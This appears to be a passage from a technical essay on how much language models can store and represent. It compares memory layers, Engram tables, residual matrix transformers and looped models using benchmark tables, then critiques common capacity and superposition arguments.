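A memory layer is closer to pure storage. It replaces the MLP in a layer with a long list of learned keys and values. The layer turns the vector at a position into a query, finds the few keys that match it best, and writes a weighted sum of their values into the residual stream.

Searching millions of keys one by one would be slow, so *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) builds each key from two halves. With 1,024 first halves and 1,024 second halves, the layer can address about a million values after comparing each half of the query with 1,024 candidates. A 12-layer model with one such memory did better than a 24-layer transformer and ran twice as fast.

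Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, enlarged the idea about a hundredfold. They replaced three of the MLPs in a model of 1.3 billion parameters with memory layers that share one list. Every version below has the same width, 2,048, and read a trillion tokens:

| Model | Total parameters | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.3 billion | 7.8 | 32.6 | 72.7 |
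| Mixture of experts | 3.5 billion | 8.1 | 31.5 | 73.7 |
| Memory, 1 million values | 3.4 billion | 13.7 | 42.9 | 75.4 |
| Memory, 16 million values | 35.6 billion | 20.1 | 58.7 | 76.4 |
| Memory, 64 million values | 138.7 billion | 20.8 | 62.1 | 77.3 |

Natural Questions and TriviaQA test factual knowledge. The largest memory nearly doubled the score on one and multiplied the score on the other by 2.7. The score on PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects with two options per question, rose by less than five points. We would expect this pattern if the memory mainly stores facts. The layer writes a single vector of 2,048 numbers at each position, however many values the memory contains.

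The gains shrink as the memory grows. Going from 16 to 64 million values added over 100 billion parameters but only 3.5 points on TriviaQA. Berges and colleagues didn't measure bits per parameter, so the extra values may store little information, perhaps because rare facts don't recur often enough in a trillion training tokens.

The weak result for the mixture of experts in the table doesn't establish that experts are poor at storing facts in general. That model had only four experts per layer, and the researchers assigned tokens to experts by one rule in training and by another in testing. The larger mixture that Cheng and colleagues trained gained almost 16 points on the same questions.

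Adding a memory with 64 billion parameters to a model with 8 billion raised its TriviaQA score from 63.6 to 68.2, but results on two programming tests were mixed. Memory can't replace everything an MLP does. In a smaller model, replacing six MLPs with memory layers gave worse performance than replacing three. All the memory layers share one list, so the three extra layers removed MLPs without adding storage.

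### A table that the text itself addresses

Cheng and colleagues at DeepSeek propose Engram, a design that retrieves rows from a large table without a search. A fixed formula selects the rows based on the last two or three tokens of the text. There are far more token sequences than rows, so some sequences have to share. The model retrieves eight separate rows for each sequence length, so two sequences rarely share all of them. It then compares the retrieved content with the residual stream, multiplies that content by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how well the two match, and adds it to the stream. This number tends to be high at the end of fixed expressions such as "Alexander the Great".

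Cheng and colleagues took their mixture-of-experts model, removed 17 of the 72 experts in each layer, and spent the same number of parameters on an Engram table. A further model has a larger table. All four models have the same width and use the same number of parameters per token:

| Model | Total parameters | TriviaQA | PopQA (facts) | BBH (reasoning) | DROP (reading) | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
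| Ordinary | 4.1 billion | 33.0 | 15.1 | 42.8 | 41.6 | 35.5 |
| Experts only | 26.7 billion | 48.8 | 19.2 | 50.9 | 55.7 | 58.4 |
| Experts and table | 26.7 billion | 50.7 | 19.4 | 55.9 | 59.0 | 60.6 |
| Experts and larger table | 39.5 billion | 51.8 | 21.2 | 57.5 | 60.7 | 62.6 |

At the same total size, the table helped less with facts than with reasoning. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because the table saves the early layers some work. An ordinary model uses several early layers to recognise a name like "Diana, Princess of Wales", and the table can supply part of the result at once. The vectors at layer 5 of the model with the table resembled those at about layer 12 of the model without it. Part of the benefit may therefore come from freeing layers for other work rather than from storing more knowledge.

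When Cheng and colleagues switched off the table in the finished model, scores on factual questions fell to between 29% and 44% of their previous level, while reading comprehension kept 81% to 93%. They conclude that the table is the main store of factual knowledge. The experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion because, as they acknowledge, the other layers were trained with the table and then had to run without it. If the table helps the model recognise names, removing it would ruin factual recall even if the experts store the answers. A model trained without the table scores only two points lower on TriviaQA.

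The design shows that storage can be physically separate from the rest of the model. Since the text alone determines which rows of the table the model needs, a computer can fetch them in advance from ordinary memory, outside the graphics chip. Keeping a table of 100 billion parameters there slowed the models by less than 3%.

### A larger stream with nearly the same weights

Mak and Flanigan (2025), in *Residual Matrix Transformers*, change the other quantity by replacing the residual stream vector with a matrix, M, that works like the simple outer-product memory. To write a data vector x, a layer adds q xᵀ to M, where q is a learned key. To read, a later layer multiplies M by its own key, r, to get rᵀM.

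In the smaller models, a data vector has 64 numbers. Keys of length 12 give a matrix of 768 numbers, the usual stream size for a model of this kind, and keys of length 64 give 4,096. Longer keys therefore let the model carry more between layers while adding very few weights. The MLP stays the same size because it reads twelve data vectors at a time, or 768 numbers, however large the matrix is.

Mak and Flanigan trained six versions with streams of 384 to 4,096 numbers, keeping parameters and computation within 1% of each other. Text prediction improved with each increase in stream size. The model with a 4,096-number stream reached the final loss of the 768-number model after 25% fewer training tokens. At 768 numbers, the new design did about as well as an ordinary transformer, with a loss of 3.42 against 3.43, so the gain seems to come from the size of the stream and not from the matrix form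 alone.

So a larger stream is useful even when the model has no more room to store facts. Less interference between features would explain this, but so would easier training. The researchers measured neither the number of active features nor the interference between them. They did find that signals stay more even in size through most parts of the new design, which can help training.

It is unclear how the stream's size affects recall of facts. The main comparison on other tasks was between a transformer with 405 million parameters and a matrix model with 305 million parameters and a stream four times as large. The matrix model scored one to three points higher on five multiple-choice tests, mostly of science and common sense, and was much better at predicting the last word of a passage. These tests don't measure how many separate facts a model can recall, and the two models also differ in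 their attention layers. A training step took 7.2 seconds for the matrix model and 4.1 seconds for the transformer.

Hyper-connections enlarge the stream by running several residual streams side by side, with learned weights that control how information moves between them. Cheng and colleagues use four such streams in their models, so each position carries 4 × 2,560, or 10,240, numbers. They chose this design because earlier work had found that it performs better. All four of their models use it, including the ordinary one, so the results show that more weights helped while the number of streams stayed the same, but not what the extra streams contribute to factual recall or anything else.

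### The same weights, used several times

A looped model sends its vectors through the same layers repeatedly. With four loops, it does about four times the computation without any new weights or a wider stream. If computation limited storage, looping should let a model remember more.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* compares models of 1 to 40 million parameters trained on synthetic biographies of 20,000 to 500,000 people, each seen 1,000 times. Models with one loop and models with four both stored about 2 bits per parameter, so the extra loops did not increase how much they stored.

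Looping helps a great deal when a model has to combine what it knows. One test asks for the value of a nested arithmetic expression, using only the remainders after division by 23, and the model has to answer without writing down any steps. The rules of this arithmetic are few, so storage is not the difficulty. With expressions of up to 24 operations, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
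| 3 layers, used once | 11.0% |
| 3 layers, looped 4 times | 92.2% |
| 12 different layers | 34.8% |

The looped model and the one with 12 different layers do the same amount of computation, so repeating the same layers helps here. The calculation consists of similar steps, and a looped model has to learn such a step only once. Looped models also needed fewer examples to learn to answer questions that chain three facts about invented people.

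The same work includes Ouro, a looped language model with 1.4 billion parameters. It scored 41.2 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, after one loop, 67.5 after four and 64.5 after eight. The rise overstates the benefit of looping, because the model was trained to use four loops and stopping after one cuts its computation short. But the weights were identical in every case, so the model had stored the same facts each time. A model can therefore score higher on such an exam by using its stored knowledge better, as well as by storing more. The gains from memory layers and lookup tables may also come from either source.

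## What common capacity arguments count

Arguments about the capacity of language models often compare the width of the residual stream with a large number of concepts, directions, neurons or latents, but the conclusion may be about something other than what was counted. Four of these arguments are common enough to check one by one.

### More concepts than dimensions

The best-known argument for superposition is based on how much models know. Garg and colleagues argue cautiously that generating text takes a vast number of concepts, so a model that does it well appears to need more features than dimensions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) starts from a similar premise, that a model has to represent over 50,000 tokens, as well as more abstract concepts, in at most a few thousand dimensions.

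The concepts that a model needs across all texts belong to its stock, *M*. Superposition at a layer requires that layer's dictionary, *m*, to be larger than the width, *d*, and a large stock doesn't guarantee this. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives an extreme case in which the world contains 10 million features, but a model with a width of 10,000 represents only 10 of them.

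A model can also store a lot of knowledge without a large dictionary of features. Its weights store facts as links between features, and its layers can have different features. Features also combine, which *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) calls composition and treats as an alternative to superposition. Twenty yes-or-no features that combine freely can describe about a million things, and they fit at right angles in 20 dimensions.

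A reader's reply to *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* makes a similar substitution. The essay expresses surprise at how many latents the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet have, and the reader replied that the number of things models seem to "know" grows with the square of their width. That rate describes how much the weights can store, not how many features have a direction at one layer.

Better evidence for superposition comes from single layers. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet has about 12 million live latents. Anthropic hasn't published the model's width, but at GPT-3's width there would be nearly 1,000 latents per dimension. Some latents are fragments of a single feature, like the eleven for San Francisco. If every feature had split into eleven, there would still be about 1.1 million features, or 89 per dimension. Splitting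 also doesn't explain all the growth in latents with SAE size, since the two larger SAEs have a group of latents for earthquakes with no counterpart in the smallest one.

This evidence isn't fully independent of the hypothesis, because an SAE can learn combinations of features as separate latents. But superposition only requires the layer to have one more feature than it has dimensions. The count of 12 million would have to be about 1,000 times too high for the layer not to need superposition.

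The vocabulary provides evidence that doesn't depend on SAEs. To predict the next token, the model takes the dot product of its final vector with a separate list of weights for each token. It therefore has tens of thousands of read-outs at one layer. This alone doesn't prove superposition, since the model might build "cats" from "cat" and "plural" and so need far fewer features than tokens.

For a more specific sign, Liu and colleagues trained small networks to compress long lists of features and rebuild them, using a training setting to control how many features the networks represented. If a network kept only the most common features, its errors came from the ones it dropped. By their formula, doubling the width reduces this error by only about 13% if the *i*th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/*i*^1.2. If a network represented every feature, its errors came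 from overlaps between features, and doubling the width halved them. Four families of open language models match the second pattern, but wider language models also have more parameters, so the match is indirect evidence.

Together, these results make superposition in large models very likely, but they don't justify using the number of concepts a model knows to measure how much superposition it has. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* adds that finding many linear features is weak evidence that everything in a model is a linear feature.

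### Room for 40 million directions

A second, geometric argument counts how many directions fit in a space with little overlap. According to the textbook *Theory of Deep Learning*, a space of *d* dimensions has room for about e^(*d*ε²) directions with overlaps of at most ε, and each can represent a concept. The essay *How much superposition is there* considers 10 trillion concepts, roughly one per training token, in 8,192 dimensions. If their directions are random, a concept's largest overlap with any other is typically smaller than it would be for 100,000 concepts in 768 dimensions. It may therefore seem that the stream can hold everything a model knows.

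Guha's *Representational Capacity* gives the most detailed estimate for real models. Guha first estimates ε, the overlap a model tolerates, as the average cosine similarity between its input embeddings plus two standard deviations. This comes to 0.0645 for Llama 2 7B. Guha then calculates how many directions fit within that limit, using a formula obtained by adjusting sets of 2,000 to 32,000 vectors until their largest overlap was as small as possible.

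The result for Llama 2 7B is about 40 million directions, but it depends heavily on the formula:

| Formula for a width of 4,096 and ε = 0.0645 | Directions |
|---|---|
| Random directions, with the best proven constant: e^(*d*ε²/8) | 8 |
| Random directions, with a constant fitted to simulations: e^(*d*ε²/3.03) | 277 |
| The textbook's formula, which leaves out the constant: e^(*d*ε²) | 25 million |
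| Adjusted directions, fitted with four constants | 40 million |
| Adjusted directions, fitted with one constant: *d* × e^(*d*ε²/1.29) | 2.2 billion |

The figures of 25 million and 2.2 billion are calculated from the published formulas. The last two formulas fit the adjusted vectors about equally well, with average errors of 5% and 8%, but their results for Llama 2 7B differ by a factor of more than 50. Both results are extrapolated from at most 32,000 vectors.

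The low figures for random directions don't support Guha's conclusion that training packs directions far more tightly than chance does. The formulas require every overlap to stay below 0.0645, but the definition of ε lets some of the embeddings' overlaps exceed it. If the similarities roughly follow a bell curve, about 12 million of the 512 million token pairs exceed 0.0645, compared with only about 9,000 for random directions of the same width. The embeddings therefore overlap more than random directions do.

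According to Guha's fitted formulas, adjusting 32,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, rather than leaving them randomly placed, reduces their largest overlap from about 0.09 to 0.025. The advantage shrinks as the number of vectors per dimension grows. *How much superposition is there* treats random placement as close to the best possible, which is a stronger claim than Guha's formulas support.

Guha lists several limitations. The threshold for ε is a rule of thumb, and applying it to features assumes that they overlap about as much as embeddings do. The method doesn't work for 14 of the 45 models, whose embeddings are too similar to one another. Small changes in ε also change the estimate enormously. At a width of 8,192, raising ε from 0.05 to 0.09 increases the estimate from 240 million to 200 trillion. Guha therefore recommends using the estimate to compare models rather than as an absolute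 count.

Even comparisons between models are hard to interpret. Qwen 3 8B and Qwen 3 235B both have a width of 4,096, but the estimate is 15 million directions for the smaller model and 1.8 million for the larger one. The larger model has 29 times as many parameters and has presumably learned much more, so the estimate doesn't measure how many features a model has learned.

Guha also assumes that input embeddings, output embeddings and features all draw on one pool of directions:

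total directions ≈ 2 × vocabulary size + features

Llama 2 7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so the two sets of embeddings would use 64,000 directions, or 0.16% of the pool. This assumes that every layer must distinguish all of them. But the output embeddings are used only at the end, and the model can reuse a direction once it has cleared the feature that was using it. The estimate is therefore better treated as a limit on *m*, the size of one layer's dictionary, than on the number of features in the whole model.

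The formula also leaves out *k*, the number of active features. (Guha uses the letter k for the number of directions.) If no two directions overlap by more than 0.0645 and every active feature has strength 1, seven active features can cause a false reading of at most 0.45. With eight, the limit exceeds 0.5, so keeping each pair nearly orthogonal no longer guarantees correct readings. Most sets of features cause smaller errors than this worst case, but by the earlier calculation for random directions, 200 equally strong features would still cause nearly half a million false readings in a dictionary of 40 million.

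The weights impose another limit. If a separate neuron read each of the 40 million features, the input weights alone would number 164 billion, more than 20 times as many as Llama 2 7B has in total. Neurons can each read more than one feature, but having more directions available doesn't give the model the weights to use them. The geometry shows that a dictionary can have more than *d* features, but not how many features a model has learned or how many can be active together.

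### Thousands of neurons writing into one stream

The bandwidth argument supports the opposite conclusion, that the stream must be overcrowded. It is based on a ratio that Elhage and colleagues calculated in 2021. At the middle of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers have 100 neurons for each dimension of the stream, and so do the later layers. They therefore expected very high demand for the stream's bandwidth. By the same calculation, GPT-3 has about 2.4 million neurons in the first half of its layers, or 192 for each of its 12,288 dimensions.

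These ratios are based on the number of neurons that could write to the residual stream. Whether the stream is crowded depends on how many features are present at one position and how strong they are.

Counting only active neurons still leaves far more than one per dimension. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, a typical text activated 10% to 50% of the neurons in a layer. At those rates, 10 to 50 active neurons per dimension would have written to the stream by the middle of a 50-layer model. But an MLP adds its neurons' outputs into a single vector of *d* numbers, and many neurons can contribute to the same feature, so the number of active neurons isn't the number of separate features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, about 235 active latents per token account for nearly four fifths of the variation in what the MLPs write.

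The number of neurons matters more for computing features than for carrying them. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) uses the term "representational superposition" for the compression of many features into the residual stream. In computational superposition, a model computes more features than it has neurons, so each neuron must contribute to several. Either kind of superposition could occur without the other.

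Elhage and colleagues also described ways the architecture reduces crowding. An attention head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, so different heads can write to separate parts of the stream. A stream of 12,288 dimensions has room for 96 non-overlapping parts of 128 dimensions each. In the larger models they examined, the input and output embeddings were concentrated in a fairly small share of the dimensions, which left most of the stream free for other uses.

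The accumulation of features still causes difficulty. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) points out that layer 30 can read layer 3's output only as part of the sum, so whatever it needs from layer 3 must still be recoverable after all the additions in between. In a design called attention residuals, the model keeps the earlier outputs separate, and each layer reads a sum of them with learned weights. The multi-head version divides the vector into sections and uses separate weights for each section, without adding parameters. The design makes early features easier to recover, but a layer still reads only *d* numbers at a time.

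Some evidence also suggests that ordinary models regularly delete features from the stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) cites a finding by Gurnee and colleagues that neurons whose output weights oppose their input weights are active very often. These neurons may be deleting features, though they could have other functions. This finding and the better predictions Mak and Flanigan obtained from a larger stream suggest that stream size matters in practice, but neither shows how close the stream is to its limit. In Gemma 2 2B, the best estimate of *k* is only about a tenth of the stream's width.

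### Adding up the dictionaries of all layers

If every feature belonged to exactly one layer, a model's total number of features would be the sum of the sizes of its layers' dictionaries. *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition* (Katta, 2024) applies this in reverse, dividing a fixed total by the number of layers to get the number per layer.

Katta compares two models with the same number of parameters, which is roughly the width squared times the number of layers. One model has twice the width and a quarter of the layers of the other. Earlier work on scaling found that such changes in shape hardly affect performance, so Katta assumes that both models learn the same features. The wider model then has four times as many features per layer but only twice as many dimensions for them. It would need rarer features to keep interference down, but both models are trained on the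 same text, so a given feature is equally common for both. Katta concludes that if equally good models learn the same features, superposition can't be a complete theory of how models represent them.

The contradiction depends on dividing the total by the number of layers. Suppose both models have 50 million features in all:

| | Narrow, deep model | Wide, shallow model |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 8 |
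| Width | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Features per dimension if each feature is at one layer | 381 | 763 |
| Features per dimension if each feature is at every layer | 12,200 | 6,100 |

If features last for only one layer, the wide model is twice as crowded, as Katta says. If they persist through all the layers, it is half as crowded. Real models fall between these two cases, so equal performance doesn't imply that the wider model needs more superposition.

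Katta also relies on a formula for the smallest width that can hold a given number of features. The formula gives the limit on how crowded a layer can become, but doesn't measure how crowded it is. If the narrow model is below that limit, the wide one may be able to pack its features more tightly without losing any.

Adding up dictionaries has the same weakness, because it counts a feature again at every layer where it persists. In the earlier example from Lindsey and colleagues, this counted three features as thirteen. Adding up active features across layers also overcounts them. A crosscoder reconstructed all the layers of an 18-layer model with far fewer active latents than 18 separate SAEs needed for similar accuracy.

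The sum has no simple correction, because there is no typical number of layers per feature to divide it by. Lindsey and colleagues also trained crosscoders whose latents could cover only a limited number of neighbouring layers. Performance improved steadily as they raised that number from one layer to all of them, and no span stood out. The sum is still an upper limit on the number of different features with directions, and the size of the largest single dictionary is a lower limit.

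### Where totals do matter

Even after these corrections, the total number of features matters. Suppose "basketball" and "ethanol" are never active together, and a model gives both the same direction. A neuron that reads this direction to detect basketball will also respond to texts about ethanol, even though no other feature interferes. If the same layer has to tell the two apart, it needs different directions for them or another feature that distinguishes them.

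Features that never occur together can be packed very tightly if the model doesn't have to read them linearly. In Olah's example, on-and-off patterns of four neurons represent 16 coloured shapes, one at a time. But a linear read-out can't pick out most of the colours or shapes from this code, so the next layer could not easily respond to, say, everything green.

With linear read-outs, a larger dictionary therefore needs a little more width and many more weights.

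The number of parameters also limits how much a model can know, so knowledge tests can support conclusions about a model's size. If a model reliably recalls a billion independent facts of 10 bits each, its weights must store at least 10 billion bits. At 2 bits per parameter, that takes at least 5 billion parameters, regardless of the residual stream's width.

| Question about the model | Quantity to count | Main limit |
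|---|---|---|
| What can it know? | Stock (*M*), including the number of facts (*N*) | Number of parameters, and how often the training data repeats each fact |
| What can it represent at one layer? | Layer dictionary (*m*) | Weights that write and read the features; width has a much weaker effect |
| What can it hold at once? | Active set (*k*) at one layer and position | Width (*d*), and how much interference later layers tolerate |
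| What can it compute? | Circuits and the features they produce | Parameters, and the number of layers for calculations with several steps |
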